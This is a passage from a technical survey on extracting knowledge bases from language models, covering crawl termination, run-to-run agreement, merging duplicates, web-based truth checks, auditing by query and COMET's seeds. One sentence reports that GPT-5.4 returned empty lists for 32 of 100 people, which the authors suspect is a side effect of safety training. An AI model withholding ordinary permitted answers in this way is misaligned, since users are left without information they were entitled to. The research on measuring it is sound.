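Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024), in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, chose to stop after two rounds. Their knowledge base, Mango, records customs and attitudes in different cultures. Each assertion has a concept, a culture and a statement, for example (tipping, Japan, not a common practice).

Asking about every combination would have been wasteful. Nguyen and colleagues started with 19,940 concepts, mostly from ConceptNet, and 286 places and religions, which would make 5.7 million pairs, many of them senseless. Instead they gave GPT-3.5 either a concept or a culture and let it supply the other. A prompt about chopsticks brings up Japan and Western countries, and a prompt about Japan brings up tipping. Each kind of prompt therefore produces new subjects for the other:

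| Round | Prompts about concepts | Prompts about cultures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 19,940 seed concepts | 286 seed cultures |
| Second | 11,256 new concepts | 10,510 new cultures |

GPT-3.5 answered each prompt five times, with randomness set high. After removing malformed answers, Nguyen and colleagues had 507,780 assertions, which they grouped by meaning and condensed into 167,396 sentences. The extraction and condensing took under five hours and cost $112.

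The number of cultures grew to 38 times its original size in a single round, so the process was still far from running out of new ones. Many of the additions were variants such as "East Asian cultures" and "East Asian countries", and Nguyen and colleagues had to delete assertions about groups such as "Other cultures" and "Some parts of Asia". Open-ended phrases like these also caused trouble for GPTKB, and here they appeared within two rounds.

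Crowd workers rated a sample of 300 sentences from Mango on a scale of 0 to 2, with average scores of 1.53 for cultural relevance, 1.61 for avoiding stereotypes and 1.79 for language. Candle, a similar collection extracted from web text, scored 1.42, 1.54 and 1.67. Mango scored somewhat higher and is nearly three times as large, but the raters agreed only weakly, and a fifth of them said they weren't familiar with the cultures they were judging. The scores cover the whole collection, so they don't show whether quality fell in the second round.

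### Extending chains of events

Tonga and colleagues used recursion to build sequences. Their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph consists of if-then assertions about actions, for example about what people in Indonesia do after buying ingredients for breakfast. It uses three of ATOMIC's relations (xNeed, xEffect and oEffect) and adds xNext, for what the person wants to do next, and oNext, for what others want to do next.

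The seeds are 65 everyday topics, such as breakfast, wedding clothes and punctuality. For each topic and country, the procedure is:

1. Ask GPT-4o for as many if-then assertions as possible and store them.
2. Select the assertions with the relation xNext or oNext, since only these lead on to a further action.
3. For each one, ask GPT-4o for the steps between the two actions, and store those.
4. In the same prompt, ask what would happen after the second action.
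5. Compare each new follow-up action with all the actions already stored. If its similarity to the closest one is above 0.8, use the stored action in its place. Otherwise, add it as a new action that can be extended later.
6. Keep at most six of the new assertions from each list, and repeat from step 2. Stop after three rounds.

The 0.8 rule partly serves the same purpose as the named-entity filter in GPTKB. It prevents a slightly different phrase from counting as new, though it doesn't limit what kind of thing can be a subject. It also joins separate chains wherever they reach the same action. The drawback is that the stored assertion may no longer match what GPT-4o wrote, because two very similar phrases can still differ in something important, such as whether guests give money before or after a ceremony.

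The limits in step 6 keep the number of requests for extensions to at most 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 per starting assertion. Because these limits guarantee that the crawl ends, its ending doesn't show whether GPT-4o could have produced more.

Tonga and colleagues ran the procedure in English for all five countries, and in the local language for the four outside England. This produced 37,363 assertions in English and 16,709 in the other languages. Two native speakers per country then judged 50 chains in each version, deciding whether each assertion was correct, whether it was specific to the country, and whether each chain was coherent. The table shows the percentage of positive answers.

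| Country and language | Specific to the country | Correct | Coherent chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England, English | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| China, English | 80.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 |
| China, Chinese | 59.1 | 85.2 | 59.9 |
| Egypt, English | 56.9 | 89.2 | 96.1 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 13.4 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Japan, English | 72.7 | 88.3 | 42.9 |
| Japan, Japanese | 55.9 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia, English | 40.0 | 81.0 | 72.2 |
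| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.1 | 70.7 | 73.9 |

English did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all four for correctness. For Indonesia, the local language scored about two points higher on both specificity and coherence, which could easily be chance. Japanese chains scored 21 points higher on coherence than English ones about Japan, a much larger gap. Length may have contributed, because the English chains about Japan average 18 steps and the Japanese ones only four, and a longer chain has more places for an error. But the English chains about Egypt are almost as long, and the raters found 96 percent of them coherent.

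Tonga and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses cultural knowledge best in English, probably because it has seen less text in the other languages. The correctness scores fit this conclusion. The specificity scores are harder to interpret, since an assertion that isn't specific to Egypt may be true everywhere, which isn't a fault in a general commonsense knowledge base. The English assertions also weren't clearly more useful. When smaller models were given assertions as prompt examples on tests of Indonesian and Arab culture, the local-language ones helped slightly more in English prompts, and the English ones helped slightly more in local-language prompts.

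GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may handle these languages better. But in this experiment it produced 7,565 assertions about Japan when prompted in English and 2,629 when prompted in Japanese, so an extracted knowledge base can depend heavily on the language of the prompts.

### When a crawl comes to an end

Each of the large GPTKB crawls ran only once, from one seed and in one language, and Hu and colleagues stopped theirs at depth 10. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested whether such a crawl would end on its own, whether a second run would give the same result, and how much the settings matter. To make this affordable, they added a topic to GPTKB's prompts and told the model to ignore everything outside it. The topics were ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of German companies. All three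 consist of named entities, so the results concern encyclopedic knowledge.

They ran each topic ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, in English and with randomness set to zero. For Babylon, they then changed one setting at a time, trying ten seeds, ten languages, ten runs with more randomness, and two runs with each of the other models. They stopped any run that was still going after 96 hours. The counts below are averages per run.

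| Model and setting | Runs that ended | Entities | Assertions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Babylon | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 11,671 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, *The Big Bang Theory* | 10 of 10 | 163 | 1,137 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, DAX 40 | 10 of 10 | 274 | 1,656 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Babylon, other seeds | 10 of 10 | 1,683 | 11,871 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Babylon, more randomness | 10 of 10 | 1,706 | 11,920 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Babylon, ten languages | 7 of 10 | 3,896 | 30,134 |
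| gpt-oss-120b, Babylon | 2 of 2 | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Babylon | 2 of 2 | 737 | 4,131 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Babylon | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, Babylon | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
| Teuken 7B, Babylon | 0 of 2 | 5,199 | 16,550 |

GPT-4.1-mini finished generating knowledge about Babylon in about three hours, but not in Italian, German or French. In those languages it kept generating longer names for things it had already mentioned. In Italian, for example, it went from "the government of Elam" to "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period". All three languages are well represented in training data, as are English, Spanish and Russian, which did not have this problem.

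The models that failed in English did so in other ways. Llama 4 Scout generated fake Wikidata-style identification numbers and treated them as entities. It also drifted off topic to the central bank of Iraq, which was founded in 1947. DeepSeek-R1 accepted "section of Babylon" as a name. Teuken, a small European model, often broke the output format. It also kept adding the syllable "mu" to a king's name, and each version counted as a new entity.

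More recent runs by Giordano and colleagues suggest that these failures are specific to a particular combination of model, language and filter. They crawled Babylon in German and Italian with Llama 3.3 70B, using Gemma 4 26B to pick out the entities. Both runs ended, even without merging duplicate names. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in about an hour in 2025, was still running when it reached a six-hour limit. Without merging, the run had queried only 2,175 of the 7,129 entities found.

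Giordano and colleagues also ran the largest crawl known to have ended by itself, in which Gemma 4 26B spent 6.3 days on the topic of Germany and produced 223,237 assertions about 29,423 entities. They note that the outcome becomes visible while a crawl is still running. In a healthy run the queue grows and then drains, while in a failing one it keeps growing and the log fills with nearly identical names.

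Nobody has shown that a crawl without a topic would end. Giordano and Razniewski point out that it would run forever if the model kept inventing things in even one subtopic. They suggest choosing a cutoff based on Babylon, the deepest of their topics, which was finished after about 20 layers. A crawl that stops at layer *n* should then have completed every subtopic it reached by layer *n* − 20. By that rule, Hu and colleagues' ten layers were too few to guarantee that any subtopic was complete, though they might have been enough for one like the DAX 40, which needed eight.

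### How much two crawls agree

Two runs with identical settings produce knowledge bases of similar size but different contents. The number of entities in the ten Babylon runs varied by about 12 percent around the average. To compare the entity names, Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of names that two runs shared by the number that appeared in either. This measure, the Jaccard similarity, was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for *The Big Bang Theory* and 0.51 for the DAX 40.

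About a third of the entity names in the combined list from two Babylon runs appear in both runs in exactly the same form. If two runs have 1,000 names each and share 500, the combined list has 1,500 names and the similarity is 0.33, so a third of the combined list corresponds to about half of the names in each run. Counting near-identical names such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" as matches raises the share with a match to 58 percent for Babylon and 69 percent for the DAX 40.

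The model's answers vary even with randomness set to zero. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, and it usually gave either about 21 assertions or about 38. The average overlap among the shorter answers was 0.67. A crawl multiplies such differences, because if one answer leaves out an entity, the crawl may never reach the entities it would have led to. Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 entities that one Babylon run had found and another had missed. The second run had missed them mainly because it never found the entity that led to them. The Celestial Bull, a creature from the Gilgamesh epic, has seven assertions in two of the ten runs and none in the other eight.

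Well-known entities are more stable. The overlap was 0.51 for the quarter of Babylonian entities with the most entries in Wikidata, and 0.22 for those not in Wikidata. An entity's absence from a single crawl is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it, especially if the entity is obscure.

Keeping only what several runs have in common makes the result more stable. For Babylon, Giordano and Razniewski used three sets of three runs and kept the entities that appeared in every run of a set. Each set left between 564 and 689 entities, and 75 percent of these had a close match in the other sets, compared with 58 percent for single runs. This takes three times as much computing as a single run and produces a knowledge base less than half the size.

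The next table shows the results of changing the settings. Variation in size is the standard deviation of the number of entities, divided by the average number.

| What changed between runs | Variation in size | Exact overlap of names | Names with a close match (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58.3 |
| Seed | 0.10 | 0.33 | 57.9 |
| Randomness | 0.08 | 0.32 | 57.2 |
| Model | 0.43 | 0.27 | 49.7 |
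| Language, translated into English | 0.90 | 0.06 | 28.1 |

Using a different seed or more randomness changed the results no more than rerunning the crawl with the same settings. The seeds ranged from King Hammurabi to minor gods, so the starting point hardly matters as long as the crawl can run to the end.

Changing the model had a moderate effect, but this row includes only the three models whose runs ended. Including Llama 4 Scout, with its 440,000 entities, would have made the variation far greater. Changing the language had by far the largest effect, with results ranging from 412 entities in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian before Giordano and Razniewski stopped that run. Machine translation explains some of the low overlap, since it may translate the same name in different ways, but it doesn't explain the difference in size.

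### Which results probably hold for common sense

The effect of language is the most likely to carry over, because Tonga and colleagues found it with commonsense assertions too. Their English and local-language versions differ greatly in size and in native speakers' ratings. Extraction in a single language will probably find only part of the common sense the model can state.

Two runs of a commonsense crawl would probably share fewer exact assertions than two runs on Babylon, because people and models can describe calling a locksmith in dozens of ways but usually refer to Hammurabi in only one. The runs might still agree well in meaning, since everyday things are very well known and well-known entities were the most stable. Neither Mango nor the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph can be used to test this, because each comes from a single extraction.

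Sampling with more randomness might also make a bigger difference for commonsense knowledge than it did for Babylon. A question about what people do after a meal has many good answers of similar probability, so there are more to sample from than for a question about a king's date of birth.

The seed matters in a short crawl, which stays close to where it started. The finding that the seed doesn't matter comes from crawls that ran until nothing new turned up, whereas the commonsense projects stopped after two or three rounds. A different set of 65 topics would presumably have given Tonga and colleagues a very different graph.

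Termination is the least likely to carry over to commonsense knowledge. The crawls on Babylon ended because the filter let through only names, and the ones in Italian, German and French failed when the model began building longer and longer phrases. A commonsense crawl consists of such phrases from the start. Limiting it to a topic such as cooking might help, as might a rule like Tonga and colleagues' for replacing similar phrases, but nobody has yet run one to see whether its queue empties. The experiment needn't be expensive, since Giordano and Razniewski paid OpenAI about $80 for all their runs with GPT-4.1-mini, including trials.

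## Merging duplicates, checking truth and auditing by query

An extraction run produces millions of assertions as plain text. The same belief can appear in several wordings, so counting the assertions overstates the number of distinct beliefs. In the raw output that Hu and colleagues got from GPT-4o-mini, "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf" were three different relations. Even after cleaning, their knowledge base had separate entries for "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe", so a count of European rivers would include the Elbe five times.

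One word can also mean several things, so a usable knowledge base must split entries as well as merge them. "Munich" is the name of both a city and a 2005 Steven Spielberg film, and a base that files assertions by name alone puts the film's cast and the city's population in the same entry. Everyday words cause the same problem, since "bat" can mean a flying animal or a wooden club.

### How GPTKB merges relation names

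The GPT-4o-mini crawl produced 788,000 relation names. Hu and colleagues computed an embedding for each and sorted the names by how often the model had used them. Starting with the most common, their software compares each name with all the more frequent ones and finds the closest. If the similarity is above a threshold, the name joins that relation's group. Otherwise it starts a new group. The threshold depends on frequency:

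threshold = 1.4 × log(uses of this name) / log(uses of the most common name), but never below 0.75 or above 0.95

The threshold for merging is lower for rare names, because a rare name is probably a variant of a common one, while a name with 100,000 uses probably has its own meaning. Given that the most common relation in the knowledge base, "instance_of", has 3.1 million uses, the threshold is 0.75 for names with fewer than about 3,000 uses and 0.95 for names with more than about 25,000.

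In the following example the names, uses and similarities are invented, but the thresholds come from the formula.

| Name | Uses | Closest more frequent name | Similarity | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deathPlace | 100,000 | birthPlace | 0.90 | 0.95 | starts its own group |
| placeOfBirth | 10,000 | birthPlace | 0.92 | 0.86 | joins birthPlace |
| placeOfBurial | 1,000 | placeOfBirth | 0.80 | 0.75 | joins birthPlace |

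The first two decisions are right, but the last one wrongly treats burial places as birthplaces. "placeOfBurial" is rare, so it gets the most lenient threshold. It also joins its closest neighbour's existing group, even if it isn't similar to "birthPlace" itself.

This procedure reduced the 788,000 relations to 567,000. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on the larger knowledge base from GPT-4.1 and reduced 936,000 relations to 381,000. Some merges were wrong. Ghosh and colleagues found that the software had combined "founder" with "founder of", which point in opposite directions.

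Among entities, Hu and colleagues merged only people, and only when two entries had the same birth date, very similar names and at least 30 percent of their assertions in common. They did not merge rivers, so the Elbe has five entries. Such duplicates can be useful to someone inspecting the model, because each one records its answer to the same question in slightly different words. Three of the Elbe entries give its length as 1,094 kilometres and two give 1,091. It makes sense to record such disagreements before merging hides them.

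### Disambiguation during extraction

Merging after the crawl can't repair an entry that stands for several things. If the prompt contains only "Munich", the model will probably describe the city, so the crawl never collects the facts about the film and there is nothing to split off later.

GPTKB 2.0, the base of 38.4 million assertions from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, avoids this by working out what each name refers to during the crawl. Every entity has an identification number, a name, a short description and a list of other names. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* explains the procedure using the assertion (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich):

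1. Software finds the five existing entities with the most similar names.
2. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, reads the assertion and the descriptions of these five. It picks a match, answers that none fits, or answers that it is unsure.
3. If none fits, GPT-5.1 writes a description based on the assertion. An actor's notable work called "Munich" must be the film.
4. GPT-5-mini compares this description with those of existing entities that have exactly the same name.
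5. If there is still no match, the film becomes a new entity. When its turn comes in the queue, the prompt includes the description, so the model gives facts about the film.

Step 4 handles names that many entities share. The base has 309 called "Faculty of Law", one per university, so the right one may not be among the first five candidates. In a smaller test run without this step, 22 of 100 merges went to an entity that had a duplicate elsewhere in the base.

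If the crawl processed two mentions of a new entity at the same time, the software would find no match for either and create two entries. It therefore holds back similar names until one of them is in the knowledge base. The crawl took 70 days, compared with 27 hours for the first GPTKB.

Merging reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities, and 131,990 entities that share a name with another now have their own entries. Manual checks of 100 cases each found that 98 percent of merges between identical names and 91 percent of merges between different names were correct. All 100 pairs of same-named entities that the system had kept separate were different entities. Merges of relations were less accurate, with 89 percent correct.

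GPTKB Studio lets anyone run this procedure with any topic and model. In its evaluation, which used smaller models for disambiguation, Giordano and colleagues judged 78 percent of merges correct, but they sampled only 61, so the true figure could be anywhere from 66 to 89 percent. Of 55 entities the system declared new, 82 percent had no match among the candidates. In most errors, the system merged things that are related but distinct. In the German run on Babylon, for example, it merged "Sonnengott", the general word for a sun god, into the particular god Shamash.

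### What merging does to counts

A count can be badly wrong even if every assertion behind it is reasonable. A version of GPTKB 2.0 without disambiguation lists 365 members of the Eurozone, mostly because the model uses many names for the same countries. With disambiguation, the count falls to 30. The actual number is 21, and part of the remaining surplus comes from separate entries for countries and their governments.

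Too much merging has the opposite effect. If "sun god" is merged into Shamash, the knowledge base loses an entity, and assertions about sun gods in general are wrongly attached to Shamash.

Giordano and colleagues offer a setting that makes merging more cautious. On Babylon, it raised the share of correct merges from 73 to 87 percent, but the number of entities rose from 662 to 1,104. Three runs at the standard setting differed by only about 22 entities, so the setting must account for almost all of the increase. The number of entities therefore depends partly on the software and does not measure only the model's knowledge.

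The distortion probably affects some subjects more than others. Famous things have more names (GPTKB 2.0 has 128 for the United States), so too little merging overcounts them most. Too much merging is more likely to absorb obscure things into similar famous ones. Either error can create a difference between two groups that isn't in the model.

### Why phrases are harder than names

Anyone can look up whether "The Big Apple" and "New York City" are the same place. "See patients" and "visit patients" don't refer to a single object, so there is nothing to look up, and whether to merge them depends on the subject and the purpose of the count. The two phrases mean almost the same thing for a doctor, but for a hospital chaplain, "visit patients" is right and "see patients" sounds odd. Even when the subject is a doctor, someone listing what doctors do should merge the phrases, while someone asking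 whether the model associates doctors with home visits should keep them separate.

Embedding similarity is also less reliable for phrases. Phrases with opposite meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so "lock the door" and "unlock the door" can have very similar embeddings. A threshold low enough to merge "prescribe medication" with "write a prescription" might merge those opposites too.

For a commonsense base, it seems safest to merge only objects that share a subject and relation, and to have a model compare the whole assertions, as GPTKB 2.0 does. The database should keep each original phrase alongside the group it was merged into, so that anyone can undo the merge. An analyst can then run each count with both strict and loose merging, and distrust any result that appears with only one.

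### Checking truth against the web

Nobody can check 100 million assertions by hand, so researchers check a sample automatically. Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 assertions from the GPT-4o-mini base. For each one, software searched the web for the subject and object together, and a second model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged whether the top five snippets supported the assertion. It classified 31 percent of the assertions as following from the snippets, 7 percent as contradicted by them, 1 percent as implausible, and the remaining 61 percent as only plausible.

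The result is hard to use because that middle group is so large. An assertion can be judged plausible because it is true but too obscure for five snippets to mention, or because it is only a good guess, so the share of true assertions could be anywhere from about 31 to 92 percent.

The same kind of check on GPTKB v1.5 gave 75.5 percent true, 5 percent plausible and 19.5 percent false. The share of false assertions nearly tripled, even though GPT-4.1 is a better model than GPT-4o-mini. The judge had three categories instead of four, and probably sorted doubtful cases differently. A manual check of 100 assertions from v1.5 found 75 correct and 14 wrong, so the automatic judge may have labeled somewhat too many assertions false.

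Ratings also depend on whether the judge is given a description of the subject. In GPTKB 2.0, a judge with web search rated 92.8 percent of assertions true and 0.5 percent false. When the test was repeated without the description, it rated 80 percent true and 7.7 percent false. For example, a judge without the description could assume that an assertion about the film *Munich* is about the city and rate it false.

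Some errors come from processing rather than from the model. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 assertions from v1.5 that they couldn't confirm. In 32 of them the object was wrong, though usually related to the right answer. Nine had an obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent subject, and nine had a strange relation, probably because of bad merging. One of these nine gives the television series *Connections* the "method" tt0078588, which is its IMDb identifier. GPT-4.1 most likely generated the correct number under a different relation name that the clustering then replaced, in which case the entry isn't evidence of a false belief in the model.

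### Open knowledge evaluation

Live web searches give different results from month to month. Giordano and Razniewski's method, open knowledge evaluation, instead uses evidence collected in advance, so every model is checked against the same texts. Their benchmark, BeQu, covers 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia, each with its article and up to 20 web documents. A model extracted about 110 reference facts per subject from these texts. Each tested model is scored on precision (the share of its assertions that the texts support) and recall (the share of the reference facts that it stated).

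The judge, Gemma 4 26B, agreed with a human on 80 percent of 200 test cases. It accepted 91.5 percent of facts taken from the Wikipedia articles and 2.2 percent of facts whose objects had been swapped for wrong ones. A precision of about 92 percent is therefore close to the highest score the test can measure.

Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models, but not the newest ones, such as GPT-6 or Gemini 4. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8 percent, but its output included only 8.9 percent of the reference facts. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 34.9 percent, with a precision of 64 percent.

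Recall measures what a model outputs under particular settings, so low recall doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the facts. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17.2 to 30.6 percent when it was set to reason for longer, with no change to its weights. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect is a side effect of safety training.

They also asked three models about 100 things that don't exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. This test is useful before a crawl because the crawl may never end if the model invents things.

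### Why web checks suit common sense badly

These methods rely on someone having written the fact down. Because of reporting bias, a search may find no support for commonsense assertions that nobody doubts. It may also find support for bad ones, such as the one in Ascent++ about an explorer's running shoes.

If the snippets don't show whether a statement is true, the judge has to rely on its own estimate of how plausible it is. One language model is then grading another that was trained on much the same text, so the two may agree because they share a mistake.

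Many commonsense assertions also hold only for some people. For example, "Guests take off their shoes at the door" is true only in some countries. Web pages can't establish whether such an assertion is true, so the natural alternative is to ask people.

### How far people agree on common sense

People agree less about common sense than the term suggests. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) analysed 2,046 people's ratings of 4,407 statements. Raters said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed.

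Each statement's score combines how close the raters were to unanimity with how well they predicted the majority view. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that running a country takes experience, and 21 expected others to agree, which gives a score of 83 percent. To see how stable these scores are, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two random halves. The scores from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

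Some of the apparent disagreement is due to chance, which lowers the correlation between small groups. Each statement had about 23 raters, so each half had only 11 or 12. Still, most projects in this field have used fewer than a dozen raters per assertion, and even a dozen gives unstable results.

Statements of fact scored about nine points higher than opinions, and statements about the physical world scored higher than those about social life. A knowledge base of assertions such as (shoes, UsedFor, protect feet) is therefore easier to check than one about motives and feelings, such as ATOMIC.

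Common sense can vary by region, even within one country. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked five people from each of five regions of India about everyday customs. The usual gift for new parents was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west. The researchers counted a region as having an answer only if at least four of its five participants gave the same one. All five regions had an answer to 132 of the 515 questions, and they shared the same answer on 52 of those (39.4 percent).

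These figures are rough because there were only five people per region. They also depend on the rule for merging answers. Madhusudan and colleagues counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers, and a looser rule would have resulted in higher agreement.

Other studies have similar findings. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people were nearly evenly split on some conflicts between custom and personal preference, and that they disagreed most about their own country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour are in 10 situations. The models understate the differences between societies, so a second model acting as judge might mark a local custom as false.

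Existing commonsense benchmarks don't solve the problem, because their answers also come from particular groups of people. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found that models' scores on four such benchmarks consistently predicted the models' results on only a few of eight related tasks.

A commonsense knowledge base should therefore include the share of people who accept each sampled assertion and describe the people asked. If 55 percent accept an assertion, calling it true or false would be misleading.

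### Auditing by query

Once the knowledge base is in a database, an auditor can answer some questions about the model with a single query that looks for patterns, without checking individual assertions. Nguyen and Razniewski did this with their COMET bases, and the GPTKB projects apply it to named entities.

Marriage is a good test because a base that contains (A, spouse, B) should also contain (B, spouse, A). Of 318,000 spouse assertions from GPT-4o-mini, only 8,000 (2.5 percent) had a counterpart. In v1.5, 16 percent did.

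A counterpart may be missing because the crawl didn't reach B, because B's list of facts was too short to include a spouse, or because B appears under another name. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether incomplete extraction was the cause by asking GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouses. It gave the expected name in 9 percent of cases, gave nothing in 13 percent, and made up a name in the rest. Incomplete extraction therefore explains only a small part of the gap. However, some of the original assertions were probably false and so had no correct counterpart.

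The test shows that GPT-4.1 often can't recall a marriage when starting from the less famous partner. Ghosh and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric, because it might still answer correctly that if A is married to B, then B is married to A.

In a simple count of the nationalities in v1.5, 31.5 percent are American, while Americans make up 4.3 percent of the world's population. Indians account for 3.6 percent of the entries and 18.2 percent of the population, and Chinese people for about 1 percent of the entries and 17.6 percent of the population. Ghosh and colleagues plausibly attribute this imbalance to the training text, but the crawl used only English prompts, and the prompt language can greatly change a knowledge base. Running the same crawl in Hindi or Chinese would show how much of the imbalance comes from the model rather than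 from the English prompts.

An audit that counts stated attributes can mislead because it measures when a model mentions something, which may differ from what the model would answer if asked about everyone. The GPT-4o-mini base labels 15,000 people as female and 8,000 as male, yet more of the people in it have male first names (47 percent) than female ones (37 percent). The model apparently mentions gender more often when the person is a woman, which may also explain why v1.5 has over three female politicians for every male one. GPTKB 2.0, from a newer model, has 70,000 men and 34,000 women.

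The most convincing audit concerns the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. Ghosh and colleagues found 2.7 million assertions with dates in v1.5. The number drops sharply around mid-2024, and of 232 deaths dated to 2024, fewer than 20 are from June or later. This result can be checked independently, because OpenAI gives June 1, 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-4.1.

Looking at the assertions behind a pattern helps explain it. The years 1753 and 1758 stand out in the eighteenth century, with 2,934 and 4,233 mentions. Most of these come from a relation that records when a species was first described, and in those years Carl Linnaeus published the works that are the starting point for the scientific names of plants and animals.

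### A similar audit for common sense

Ghosh and colleagues also compared gender across professions. Among the people in v1.5 whose gender is stated, there are 39.5 female nurses for every male nurse, and 0.38 female software engineers for every male one. The ratio for actors is 0.03, but only because "actress" is a separate profession, so the two need to be merged before this comparison is meaningful.

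These are counts of individual people. A commonsense base could show what the model states about nurses or engineers in general, through assertions such as (nurse, HasProperty, caring). An audit might work like this:

1. Choose about 40 occupations and ask the model 20 times what a typical member of each is like, with the same wording and some randomness. The prompt shouldn't suggest any traits.
2. Store every answer, then merge traits that mean the same, such as "caring" and "compassionate", keeping the original words.
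3. For each occupation, count how many of the 20 answers contain each trait.
4. Divide by the average count for the other occupations.

The last step is needed because of stock answers. In this invented example, "hard-working" is the most common trait for nurses but says almost nothing about them:

| Trait | Answers about nurses (of 20) | Average for other occupations (of 20) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
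| hard-working | 18 | 17 | 1.1 |
| caring | 16 | 4 | 4.0 |
| ambitious | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

The ratio for "ambitious" would be the most interesting result, since few people would think to ask a model whether nurses lack ambition. But it could also result from how duplicates were merged. If the model calls engineers "ambitious" and nurses "dedicated to their careers", the difference may be only in wording, so the auditor should repeat the count with looser merging that groups such phrases together. Running the prompts in a second language would show whether the pattern depends on English.

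The auditor could check whether the model's associations are unusual by asking a few hundred people the same open question and calculating the same ratios. People also hold stereotypes about occupations, so a close match would mean that the model repeats those stereotypes but wouldn't show that they are true.

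## Separating what the model knew from what the seeds taught it

A COMET model trains on between a hundred thousand and two million seed assertions before it is queried. If it states that a doctor can save lives, it may have learned this from general text in pretraining, from a seed about doctors, or from seeds about surgeons and ambulances. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, but they can find out by changing the training and seeing which answers change.

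### Training the same network from scratch

In the most direct check, Bosselut and colleagues trained COMET's network on the same seed assertions but started from random weights instead of GPT's. The assertions were this version's only training text, so whatever it got right came from them.

| Measure | With pretraining | From scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATOMIC, answers accepted (%) | 56.5 | 49.5 |
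| ConceptNet, answers accepted (%) | 91.7 | 83.5 |
| ConceptNet, assertions not among the seeds (%) | 59.3 | 36.2 |
| ConceptNet, objects not among the seeds (%) | 3.75 | 6.0 |

The ATOMIC scores are for beams of ten answers, so they are lower than COMET's score for single answers. On both collections, the network without pretraining scored about 90% as high as the pretrained model.

A high acceptance rate for COMET is no evidence of what GPT learned in pretraining if a network trained from scratch comes within eight points of it. This doesn't mean that nine tenths of COMET's good answers came from the seeds, because GPT may well have learned from web text that bread is a food, while the from-scratch network learned it from ConceptNet.

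The ConceptNet score is so high partly because a model can do well on the test by memorizing the training set. In *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*, Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) compared the training set with the test set that COMET later used. They judged about 87 percent of the test assertions to be minor rewordings of training assertions, though in some cases under a different relation. For example, (egg, IsA, food) is in the test set and (egg, IsA, type of food) is in the training set. In a random sample of ConceptNet, the figure was only 31 percent. The high-confidence assertions in the test set tend to be ones that many volunteers entered in slightly different words.

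The effect of pretraining is easier to see in single answers. The only seed about mangoes was (mango, UsedFor, salsa). When asked what a mango is, the from-scratch network output "spice", which is reasonable for something that goes into salsa. The pretrained version output "fruit", which most likely came from GPT's training text. Bosselut and colleagues picked this one example, but anyone with both versions could list every question on which they disagree, and that list would be more useful to an inspector than either score.

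### Counting what is new

An easier check is to look up each answer in the seeds. Of COMET's ConceptNet assertions, 59 percent were new, but only 3.75 percent had a new object. Nearly all of the new assertions therefore link a subject to a phrase that was already an object in the seeds.

In *Commonsense Knowledge Graph Reasoning by Selection or Generation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) went back to the answers that human raters had judged and counted the new objects again. They found that about 96.4 percent of the objects were already in the training set, for both ATOMIC and ConceptNet. Bosselut and colleagues had reported 9.7 percent new objects for ATOMIC, but their count treated "being hungry" and "Being hungry" as different. The few objects that were new had close equivalents among the seeds, such as "learn about current event" for "know about current event". Wang and colleagues conclude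 that COMET generates no new concepts.

That matters if the aim is to find new concepts, but a new object is a poor sign of knowledge from pretraining. "Fruit" is not a new object, yet (mango, IsA, fruit) is the best evidence of such knowledge in the experiment. On ConceptNet, the from-scratch network produced more new objects than the pretrained one.

New assertions are a better sign, since the pretrained version produced far more of them (59 percent against 36). Some of them are near-copies, though. COMET's (doctor, CapableOf, save life) counts as new because the seed was "save person life". To find out how common this is, Bosselut and colleagues measured edit distance:

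1. Take a new assertion and find the seeds with the same subject and relation.
2. Remove stop words, such as "of" and "the", from the objects.
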